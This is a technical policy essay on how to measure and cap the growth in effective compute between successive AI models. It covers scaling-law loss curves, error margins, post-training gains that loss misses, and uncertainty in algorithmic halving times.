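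## Measuring the step to one particular new model

A developer that has finished training a new model can work out its step without a historical rate, by measuring the model's loss and calculating how much compute a fixed older method would have needed to reach it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to track effective compute in much this way. The result is only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of how the older method's loss falls with compute, and it leaves out most of what a model gains after pre-training.

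### From a loss to an amount of compute

A reference curve gives the loss L that a stated older method reaches with compute C:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

The rule has to name the older method, since different references can give different steps for the same two models. Rearranging the formula gives the effective compute of any model whose loss is L:

C = (A/(L − E))^(1/α)

The developer calculates C for the old model and for the new one, then divides. The constant A cancels:

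step = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/α)

L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute could still remove. The formula doesn't include either model's physical compute, because a model's loss already reflects the scale of its pre-training and the quality of its methods and data.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to small modern transformers (E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093). On that curve, an old model with a loss of 2.35 has an effective compute of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new model with a loss of 2.30 has about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The step is the ratio of the two, (0.45/0.40)^10.75, or about 3.5, although the losses differ by only 2%.

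### Small errors in loss

The exponent of 10.75 (1/0.093) also magnifies errors. If the developer's figure for a loss is 0.01 too low when the reducible loss is 0.40, the estimate of effective compute is too high by a factor of (0.40/0.39)^10.75, or about 1.3. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Reducible loss | Loss 0.01 too low | Loss 0.02 too low | Loss 0.05 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
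| 0.8 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 2.0× |
| 0.4 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 4.2× |
| 0.2 | 1.7× | 3.1× | 22× |

As models improve, their reducible loss shrinks, so the same error in measured loss produces a larger error in estimated compute. A regulator that specified a fixed precision for loss measurements would therefore measure each successive step less precisely.

The step is calculated from two losses, one for each model. In the example, independent errors of about 0.01 in each loss would typically make the estimated step wrong by a factor of 1.4, or by 1.7 if the errors were in opposite directions. Errors that affect both losses equally mostly cancel, which is a good reason to test both models on the same text. The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, so a developer that has changed tokenizers must first convert the losses to a common unit, such as loss per character.

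### The irreducible loss

Researchers can't measure E directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends as compute grows. Small models are still far above the level at which the curve flattens out. In the example, lowering E from 1.9 to 1.8 while keeping α fixed reduces the step from about 3.5 to about 2.8. A cap of 3 would therefore forbid the model if E is 1.9 but permit it if E is 1.8.

Published values of E differ by more than this. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of the spread is real, because E depends on the text and the tokenizer. But researchers have also obtained different values from the same training runs. The original Chinchilla paper (2022) put E at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the original runs from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure. They left out five outliers,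 models trained on very little text for their size, and got 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. With the outliers, they got 1.89.

The table applies these values to the same two models, again with α fixed at 0.093.

| Source of E | E | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 1.69 | 2.3 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without outliers | 1.82 | 2.9 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with outliers | 1.89 | 3.4 |
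| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.90 | 3.5 |
| Highest value cited by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.01 | 5.5 |

Five runs out of 245 are enough to move the step from one side of a cap of 3 to the other.

Keeping α fixed exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a researcher who assumes a different E would also refit α. The data determine the slope of the curve, which is proportional to α × (L − E), so a lower E leads to a lower α and the two changes partly offset each other. If the data determine the slope at a loss of 4.4, near the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, lowering E to 1.8 reduces α to 0.089, and the step becomes 2.9 instead of the 2.8 found with α fixed. If the reference runs had losses around 2.3, like the two models, the changes would offset almost completely and the step would stay at 3.5. The uncertainty in E therefore matters most when the reference runs are much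 smaller than the models.

The exponent is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues cite exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 from another team that used the same tokenizer and similar data. With E at 1.9, these exponents give steps between 3.0 and 3.6.

### Extending the curve beyond its data

Training a reference model as large as the newest models would cost as much as training a new flagship, so a developer has to extend the curve from smaller runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how the uncertainty in a forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from those runs. Suppose the curve is exactly right at the largest reference run but its exponent is off by 0.002. For a model with 1,000 times as much compute, the predicted reducible loss is off by a factor of 1,000^0.002, an error of 1.4%, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.16 in compute. For a model with a million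 times as much compute, the equivalent compute factor is about 1.35. Estimating the irreducible loss, E, from the same runs adds further error.

Repeated experiments show the same pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares several independent estimates of one scaling law, each fitted to 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed near the data, and small-scale laws in the same work extrapolated accurately across a factor of ten. The curves separated further out because each one eventually flattens towards its own estimate of E, and those estimates varied widely.

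Curves that fit the reference runs about equally well can give very different estimates of the compute a larger model needs to reach a given loss. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of training runs from the literature, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and Meta's runs for Llama 3. They fitted each set with the standard method, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had not found the best available fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

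These factors are the gaps between extreme curves, so a typical forecast should be closer to the truth. They also apply to the compute needed to reach a single loss, whereas a step compares two losses on the same curve, so any error that shifts the whole curve left or right cancels. An error in the exponent does not cancel, but it has a modest effect on a small step. If the true α in the example were 10% lower than 0.093, the step would be 4.1 instead of 3.5, and if it were 10% higher, the step would be 3.2.

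Tests on real large runs are more encouraging. Delphi is a public series of 88 training runs that all follow one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) used the 81 smaller runs to predict the losses of the other seven, the largest of which had 333 times as much compute as the largest of the 81. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast was off by 0.018 on average, and a plain Chinchilla fit by 0.149. The best method, which used machine learning to correct the Chinchilla fit, was off by 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 for the largest run.

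At a reducible loss of 0.4 on the example curve, a loss error of 0.018 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute, and an error of 0.149 corresponds to a factor of 30 or more. The conversion is rough because Delphi's test text has its own E and α. Still, a careful team extrapolating over a factor of 300 could estimate a model's effective compute to within a factor of two, while a team using the textbook formula could be off by far more. The Delphi comparison could identify the better method only because someone had already trained the large runs.

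Some of these errors come from the choice of equation. In *Skaling* (2026), researchers fitted several equations to low-compute runs and used them to predict the losses of 112 high-compute runs. A new equation that links the parameter and data terms had an average error of 0.60%, while the Chinchilla equation's error was 3.9 times as large. At a loss of 2.30 on the example curve, these errors are equivalent to misestimating compute by factors of about 1.4 and 4. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that newer equations did substantially better than Chinchilla's on seven runs up to 5.4 times beyond the fitted data. Both studies used runs from the public Farseer dataset, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

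The choice of reference runs also matters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that fits of the full Chinchilla equation become very uncertain if every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The parameter and data terms then shrink together, and they are hard to separate when their exponents are similar, as in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit (0.348 and 0.366). A curve of loss against total compute avoids this problem because it doesn't separate the two terms. In *Skaling*, such a curve even slightly outperformed the new equation for models near the best ratio. But a curve for one ratio doesn't describe the smaller models that developers train on extra text to save running costs.

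Published error bars can be far too narrow. The Chinchilla paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast the best number of parameters grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the paper probably used fewer than 500. The Chinchilla optimizer had stopped too early, both in the main fit and in the bootstrap, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from a separate reading of the Chinchilla figure that the interval should be more than 40 times as wide. The paper's main conclusion about balancing parameters and data held in both checks. A regulator checking a developer's reference curve would need the runs themselves, since the reported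 interval could also be too narrow.

### Benchmark scores as an alternative

A regulator may care more about what a model can do than how well it predicts text. In that case, a developer could replace the loss curve with a curve of benchmark scores against compute for the older method. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to scores from runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 percentage points.

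How much compute an error of 3 points represents depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) gives an illustration in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. At that slope, an error of 3 points is a factor of about 1.4 in compute, similar to an error of 0.01 to 0.02 in loss. Near the top or bottom of a benchmark, scores rise much more slowly, so the same 3 points represent a much larger error in compute. The researchers excluded runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing because those scores were too noisy to fit.

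*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to use small models' results on hard benchmarks. The researchers gave models hints of different strengths and fitted one equation to the scores at all eleven hint levels. They then used the smaller models in a family to predict how the larger ones would score without hints. Methods like this could make benchmark curves more useful as references, but scores also depend on how the developer trains a model after pre-training and how long it lets the model think.

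### What loss leaves out

Since late 2024, developers have added a second stage of training in which a model practises problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This stage uses reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that leads to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This can greatly improve their answers while hardly changing how well they predict ordinary text, so a reference curve for loss misses most of the gain.

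In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute would have matched the gain from reasoning. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. From the curve they read off the compute that a model without reasoning would have needed to match the score of the reasoning model o1, then divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's starting point. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave values between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

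For the Claude models, extra training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of roughly 3 to this gain, or about half of it on a logarithmic scale. Even without its extended thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. A developer can therefore raise a model's performance after measuring its step by letting it think for longer.

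The estimate is rough because it rests on few data points and on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. The fitted curve also does not account for improvements in pre-training, which may make the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain varied by task as well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking time, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, when developers had only begun to scale up RL. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions.

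Counting physical compute would also miss most of the gain. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5 on the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, or about a year of progress at the frontier.

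*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates for other techniques. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run a model can usually substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much compute to run the model can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about 10.

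Loss captures some of the benefit of distillation, because a student model that predicts text better also has a lower loss. It captures much less when the student learns from a stronger model's worked solutions during post-training. A model can also do more when it can search the web, run its own code or work inside a program that manages long tasks, but its loss stays the same.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning towards a compute threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this on older models whose general performance rose by only about 2% after developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. The gains from reasoning suggest this limit is too high for reinforcement learning. At the early stage Amodei described, a developer could have achieved a large gain with well under 15%.

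### Why this error is a bias

Random errors in a loss measurement can make a step look too large or too small, and averaging several measurements reduces them. Post-training almost always adds capability that the loss measurement doesn't capture, so a step calculated from loss understates the increase in capability, even when averaged over many measurements.

If post-training multiplies a model's effective compute by p on some set of tasks, then

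true step = measured step × (p_new/p_old)

The error disappears if the old and new models gain equally from post-training, but it matters when developers improve or expand post-training between generations, as they have since 2024. If the new model is the developer's first reasoning model and the step measured from loss is 3, Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10× would make the true step on mathematics and science problems about 30. Their range of 1× to 100× would put it between 3 and 300. For the next generation, only the further gain from post-training would count toward the step.

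Bias also accumulates faster than random error. If a gain of 2× goes unmeasured in each of four successive generations, the total unmeasured gain is 16×. Four independent random errors of the same typical size would typically combine to an error of about 4×, in either direction.

There are exceptions, since reasoning can make a model worse at some tasks, and a new model could have had less post-training than the old one. Loss can also exaggerate a step if the developer trained the new model on text that resembles the test text. None of these seems likely to offset the gains from reasoning on the tasks where reasoning helps most.

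### Developers' own figures

Developers know far more about their methods than outsiders do, but they have published little that would help anyone calculate the step to a new model. Amodei contrasted his guess of about 4× a year with the 1.68× a year (a halving time of 16 months) from a paper his team published in 2020. He gave no data, calculation or uncertainty range for the newer number. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he described it as a "4x cost decrease per year — roughly that, give or take".

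It is unclear whether Amodei's 4× includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Before offering this guess, he wrote that the 2020 figure left out efficiency and hardware, and he then used the guess as a rate of decline in training costs. If it includes cheaper hardware, it overstates the algorithmic multiplier. Removing the 30% yearly fall in hardware prices reported in *The Price of Progress* would leave 4 × 0.7 = 2.8× a year, which matches an 8-month halving time. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how Amodei reached his number.

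His essay also shows how much such a figure depends on judgement. He argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was not an unusual breakthrough. At 4× a year, he expected a model as good as the leading American ones to cost 3 to 4 times less by the time V3 appeared. He judged V3 to be about 2× worse on the scaling curve, and concluded that a training cost about 8× lower would be normal. The factor of 2 was his own assessment, and he gave the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as "a few $10M's". He was arguing for export controls, and a fast normal trend supported his claim that DeepSeek's result did not undermine them. A developer under a cap would have the opposite incentive, to report a small multiplier.

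Outsiders can check some claims about models whose parameters are public. Amodei noted that they can verify the size of DeepSeek's model but not how many tokens it was trained on, so they cannot confirm its physical compute. They can, however, estimate its effective compute by running the model on a text of their choice, measuring its loss and placing that loss on a reference curve. They cannot tell how much of the effective compute came from better methods and how much from a larger training run.

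For a closed model, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses. Ho and Berg could not determine whether OpenAI had built its reasoning model o3 on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and they had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models. To verify a step between two closed models, an inspector would need to test both on an unpublished text, see the reference runs and know what the developer had done after pre-training.

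## When the uncertainty swamps a cap and when it does not

A regulator can't measure a model's loss before it is trained. To limit the training run in advance, the regulator has to assume a halving time, estimate how far the developer's methods will have improved by then, and let physical compute grow by whatever remains of the cap. If the halving time is uncertain enough, the cap may leave no room for physical compute to grow.

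### The swamping test

The uncertainty swamps a cap if the cap allows no growth in physical compute when the algorithmic multiplier is at the upper end of its interval. That upper end corresponds to the shortest plausible halving time, T_min. For models released t months apart, the multiplier could be as high as 2^(t/T_min), so the uncertainty swamps a cap K once

t ≥ T_min × log₂ K

Since log₂ 4 is 2, the uncertainty swamps a cap of 4 once the time between two models exceeds two of the shortest plausible halving times. The two versions of the study by Ho and colleagues give three intervals for the halving time. The table shows how many months can pass before the uncertainty swamps each cap. The last column assumes that the halving time is exactly 8 months.

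| Cap | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%, preprint) | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%, preferred equation) | 2 to 22 months (90%, pooled equations) | Exactly 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 11 | 6.6 | 26.6 |

Even with no uncertainty, better methods alone would use up a cap of 4 after 16 months. At the fast end of the widest interval, they would do so after 4 months.

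The columns are not strictly comparable, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% of the estimates at the short end and a 95% interval leaves out 2.5%. At the 95% level, the preferred equation's interval starts at 2.4 months instead of 3.3, and a cap of 4 lasts 4.8 months instead of 6.6. The pooled interval at that level starts at 0.9 months, and the same cap lasts less than two months. A regulator's choice of confidence level therefore matters about as much as the choice of equation.

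Official summaries can hide this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study to say that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly 2× to 6× a year, a halving time of 4.6 to 12 months. A regulator who took that range at face value would expect a cap of 4 to last more than nine months.

### Twelve months under the widest interval

Suppose a developer releases models a year apart and the halving time is 8 months, with a range from 2 to 22. The multiplier is then 2.8, with a range from 1.5 to 64. Under a cap of 4, the developer could increase its physical compute 1.4-fold at the central estimate and 2.7-fold at the slow end. At the fast end, it would have to cut its physical compute to a sixteenth.

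If the regulator assumed 8 months and the true figure was 2, the cap would allow about a 90-fold increase in effective compute. If the regulator assumed 2 months and the true figure was 22, the new model would have less than a tenth of the old one's effective compute, and the developer would have no reason to train it.

The next table repeats the calculation for shorter gaps between models.

| Months between models | Multiplier (range) | Physical growth allowed under a cap of 4 (range) |
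|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.4) | 3.7× (2.8× to 3.9×) |
| 3 | 1.3 (1.1 to 2.8) | 3.1× (1.4× to 3.6×) |
| 6 | 1.7 (1.2 to 8) | 2.4× (0.5× to 3.3×) |
| 12 | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) | 1.4× (0.06× to 2.7×) |

The allowance shrinks every month, whichever halving time the regulator assumes. A developer that postponed a training run to do more safety testing would have to make the run smaller, so a rule meant to improve safety would give developers a reason not to delay for testing.

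### Why the uncertainty might defeat a cap

Other estimates also allow halving times close to 2 months, which suggests that the figure is not just an artefact of pooling many equations. Anson Ho's credible interval for all of training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reaches 50× a year, a halving time of 2.1 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimates about 3.5× a year. Tadepalli reports its 95% interval as about 2× to 37×, so the shortest halving time is 2.3 months. With either lower end, the uncertainty swamps a cap of 4 in less than five months.

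The central estimates also disagree. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of around 1.6× a year for algorithmic progress with a fixed dataset and model size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates from 1.5× a year, for pre-training at small scale, to 10× a year, for the whole training process. Over six months, rates of 1.5× and 10× a year give multipliers of 1.2 and 3.2. A cap of 4 would allow physical compute to grow 3.3-fold at the slower rate and 1.3-fold at the faster one, so the disagreement among central estimates does not swamp the cap. However, the permitted training run would be two and a half times larger if the regulator used the slower rate instead of the faster one.

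Researchers can disagree even when they start from the same model. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a halving time of about 9 months. Byrnes also started from GPT-2 but attributed a 40-fold saving to algorithms and data. He targeted a set of test scores instead of a loss and counted more efficient use of chips separately. These differences explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

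Averaging the studies would not necessarily give a regulator a more reliable interval. Tadepalli pooled four yearly growth rates, giving half the weight to the estimate from prices and a sixth to each of the others. He averaged the widths of the four intervals to get the width of the pooled one, which ignores how far apart their central values are. His range of about 1.5× to 7.5× a year therefore excludes one of the four estimates, about 1.1× a year, which covers only innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale. Tadepalli notes that this estimate is much lower than the others.

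He also considers a cap on how fast AI systems become cheaper to run for a given performance. It would aim to prevent AI research from accelerating by itself, the possibility he simulated. In his model, that acceleration cannot happen if each doubling of cumulative research effort yields at most one doubling of efficiency. At his central estimate, the cap would have to lower that yield by about 6%. If research effort is growing at his central rate, the necessary cut is 57% when efficiency growth is at the upper end of his range, and no cut is needed when it is at the lower end. A policymaker could not tell in advance whether such a cap would stop almost none of the efficiency gains or more than half of them.

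Gains after pre-training shorten the time a cap would last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that better post-training adds a further 3× a year to the roughly 3× from pre-training algorithms. Together they come to 9× a year, a halving time of 3.8 months, so a cap of 4 would last less than eight months even if that figure were exact. The interval from 2 to 22 months contains 3.8 months, but Ho and colleagues estimated it from pre-training alone, so it can't be used to bound the combined rate. According to Epoch AI, no existing estimate fully captures post-training, because there is too little public data on how much compute developers spend on it.

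### Why a cap might survive

These figures are averages over the field, while a cap applies to two particular models. That is a good reason to distrust a rule based on the trend. It doesn't make the next step any less uncertain, because single developers' steps appear to vary much more than the average does. A regulator can disregard the 8-month figure only if something better is available.

Direct measurement is better in one important respect, because its error depends on the reference curve and hardly at all on how much time has passed. In the earlier examples, modest errors in two losses put the step off by a factor of about 1.4, and a careful team could estimate a large model's effective compute to within a factor of 2. The error from using the trend grows with time. If a regulator assumes 8 months and the truth is 2, the multiplier is too low by a factor of

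2^(t/2 − t/8) = 2^(0.375t)

This reaches 2 after 2.7 months. With the preferred equation's median of 6.1 months and lower end of 3.3 months, it takes about seven months to reach 2. Measurement therefore helps most when a developer leaves long gaps between models.

The swamping test also works for measured steps. Suppose a developer's methods improve at the 8-month rate and its measurement may be too low by a factor of 1.4. For models six months apart, the highest plausible multiplier is 1.7 × 1.4, or about 2.4. A cap of 4 then lets physical compute grow 1.7-fold, but a cap of 2 leaves no room for growth. For models a year apart, the multiplier could be 4, which uses up a cap of 4, while a cap of 10 still allows 2.5-fold growth. So a cap of 2 is fragile even with good measurement, and a cap of 4 is workable for developers that release new generations at least twice a year.

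However, a developer can measure the full step only after it has trained the new model. Before then, it has only small trial runs, which can understate a gain that grows with scale. A rule could forbid the developer to release or use a model that turned out to be over the cap, but it could not guarantee that nobody would train one.

### Shorter gaps between models

Developers now replace their best models faster than they did in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public scale that combines scores from many benchmarks, for about a year after its release, and no model since has led for as long. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 came about three months after o1-mini, and o3 came about four months after o1. Some developers release updates only weeks apart.

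Over a three-month gap, none of the three published intervals swamps a cap of 4. Even at a halving time of 2 months, the developer could still increase its physical compute 1.4-fold. For monthly releases, the trend predicts the average step well enough that the choice of halving time barely matters.

But an error in the halving time affects every step in the same direction. A developer that assumed 8 months when the truth was 2 would understate each monthly step by a factor of only 1.3, but after twelve steps its record of the year's growth would be too low by a factor of about 23, the same error as if it had taken one step in the year. Frequent releases are therefore enough if the cap is meant to keep each model close to one that the developer has already tested, but they do not reduce the error in a yearly limit on effective compute.

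The relevant gap is also the age of the older model's methods, which may differ from the time since the last release. An update released last month may be last year's pre-trained model with a little more training. If the developer then releases a newly pre-trained model, it will include a year of pre-training improvements, but a rule based on the one-month gap would assume almost none.

### Measuring the wrong quantity

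Another objection to direct measurement is that loss can be a precise measure of the wrong quantity. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a loss curve mainly reflects the kind of progress that also occurs without reasoning, it could miss more than half of the yearly gain in capability. The comparison is rough, because developers may have put less effort into models without reasoning, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

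The choice of target also matters within a single kind of measurement. Erdil and Besiroglu found halving times of 7.7 months for an easy level of accuracy and 0.67 months for a very hard one, which give six-month multipliers of 1.7 and about 500. A regulator could measure one of these multipliers carefully and still learn almost nothing about the other.

How much damage this does to a cap depends on the gap between models. Suppose post-training adds an unmeasured 3× a year, as in Anthropic's informal estimate. Over six months this is another factor of 1.7, and the highest plausible multiplier becomes

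1.7 (pre-training) × 1.7 (post-training) × 1.4 (measurement error) ≈ 4.1

This swamps a cap of 4. For models three months apart, the same calculation gives 2.4, which leaves room for physical compute to grow about 1.7-fold. The objection is therefore strong against a cap on yearly or half-yearly generations and weaker against one on quarterly steps. It is strongest for a developer's first reasoning model, where the gain from a single change in post-training could exceed the cap.

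A regulator could reply that the cap is meant to restrict only pre-training and that other rules cover the rest. Such a cap would be enforceable, but it would permit the kind of progress that has probably contributed most to the recent rise in capabilities.

### Whether past rates still hold

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and capabilities have improved faster since then. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speedup in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the size of the speedup is also highly uncertain.

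A faster rise in capability could come from algorithms, physical compute or longer thinking, so these findings do not translate directly into a halving time, but they do suggest what is possible. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, a 90% faster rise means that the logarithm grows 90% faster. Suppose physical compute had been growing fivefold a year and the halving time had been 8 months. If progress in physical compute and algorithms sped up equally, the halving time would now be 4.2 months. If algorithms accounted for all of the acceleration, it would be 2.4 months.

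A halving time of 4 months instead of 8 raises the six-month multiplier from 1.7 to 2.8. Under a cap of 4, physical compute could then grow 1.4-fold instead of 2.4-fold. With a halving time of 2.4 months, the multiplier would be over 5, and the developer would have to cut its physical compute. The interval from 2 to 22 months includes halving times of 4 and 2.4 months, but the preprint's interval starts at 4.5 months and excludes them. The wide interval is therefore safer for 2026, even though part of its width comes from equations that fit the old data somewhat worse.

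The faster pace seems to have held steady through September 2026, at least for released models. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored about 143 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, an average gain of about 13 points a year.

Evidence from inside the companies is less settled. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Globaia, METR's later estimate that progress at the company had about doubled was higher than the figure in Anthropic's system card mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The pace may have increased between the two assessments, or AI may have caused only part of the increase. Either way, a regulator who watched only released models would notice an acceleration late.

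*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much AI systems would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. In its model, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Its rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, though it suggests the figure has been increasing. The paper also predicts that AI will help more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce growth spurts that fade when the improved part reaches its limit. For example, a developer whose chips run at 50% of their theoretical speed can gain at most a factor of 2 by using them better. Such spurts would make past averages an even worse guide to a single step.

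A cap could itself change the rate. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the growth rate of the algorithmic multiplier A is proportional to that of the compute used for experiments, E:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Here λ describes how much extra experiments speed up research, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the growth rate of E halved, the rate of algorithmic progress would also halve, within months or perhaps a little longer. The model assumes that compute is the main constraint on research, so it does not account for AI systems that speed up research without more compute.

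A cap on new models probably would not slow experiments much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs. The cap would not restrict the other 90%, and a developer that could not use all its chips for a larger model might use the surplus to find better algorithms. The halving time could then be shorter than it was before the cap.

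## How a regulator could set a conservative margin

To keep true steps between generations under a cap, a regulator has to hold measured steps to a maximum below that cap. The margin needed depends on the size of the measurement errors, whether they are random or biased, and how often the regulator will accept a breach.

### A margin for measured steps

Errors in effective compute are factors, so they are easiest to handle as logarithms, which add. Suppose the logarithm of the measured step differs from that of the true step by an error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard error of σ. A developer measures a step M, and the regulator knows nothing else about the model. The true step exceeds the cap K only if the logarithm of the measured step is too low by more than ln K − ln M. The chance of this is p when the gap equals zσ, where z is the number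 of standard errors that a normal error exceeds with probability p. To keep the chance at or below p, the regulator can therefore permit a measured step of at most

M = K × e^(−zσ)

For p = 5%, z is 1.645. Suppose 90% of measurements fall within a factor of 1.3 of the true step, and the rest are equally likely to be too high or too low. Then 1.645σ = ln 1.3 = 0.262, so σ is 0.16 and the margin is a factor of 1.3. Under a cap of 4, the largest permitted measured step is 4/1.3, or about 3.1. At p = 5%, the margin always equals the factor that bounds the 90% interval.

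The table gives the largest permitted measured step under a cap of 4 for other errors and other values of p.

| 90% of measurements within a factor of | p = 10% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

In the last cell, the new model would need less effective compute than the old one, so measurement error alone swamps the cap.

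A regulator needs to know exactly what a quoted error means. Independent errors of 0.01 in two losses typically make the measured step wrong by a factor of 1.4. At p = 5%, the permitted step is 2.3 if that factor is the standard error, but 2.9 if 90% of measurements fall within it. Anthropic's old buffer left a factor of 1.5, which would be enough at p = 5% only if 90% of measurements fell within that factor.

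The formula limits how often a developer exceeds the cap but not by how much. With an error factor of 1.3, the true steps in the worst 5% of cases would typically be around 4.3. If σ were four times as large, the regulator could keep the chance of a breach at 5% by permitting a step of only 1.4, but the true steps in those breaches would typically be around 5.2.

Correcting for bias requires a separate factor. If the measurement misses a gain of B, the permitted step becomes K × e^(−zσ)/B. An unmeasured post-training gain of 3× a year is 1.7× over six months, which would reduce the permitted step from 3.1 to 1.8. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, cite estimates that post-training techniques can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a new model had an unmeasured gain of that size over its predecessor, no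 margin could make a cap of 4 workable, because the gain alone would exceed the cap.

### A margin for the historical trend

To limit a training run in advance, a regulator could divide the cap by the largest plausible algorithmic multiplier:

permitted growth in physical compute = K / 2^(t/T_min)

If models are six months apart and the cap is 4, a regulator that assumes a shortest halving time of 4.5 months would let the developer's physical compute grow 1.6-fold. At 3.3 months it could grow 1.1-fold, and at 2 months the developer would have to halve its physical compute. These halving times are the lower ends of the three intervals from Ho and colleagues, so the regulator's choice of interval decides whether the developer can scale up at all.

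Measuring a developer's progress usually allows more growth in physical compute than the trend rule does. Under a permitted measured step of 3.1, physical compute could grow 1.8-fold over six months if the developer's methods improved at the 8-month rate, and 3.1-fold if they did not improve. The trend rule gives every developer the same allowance, so it is too strict for one that has found nothing new and too lax for one that has just made an advance like the transformer.

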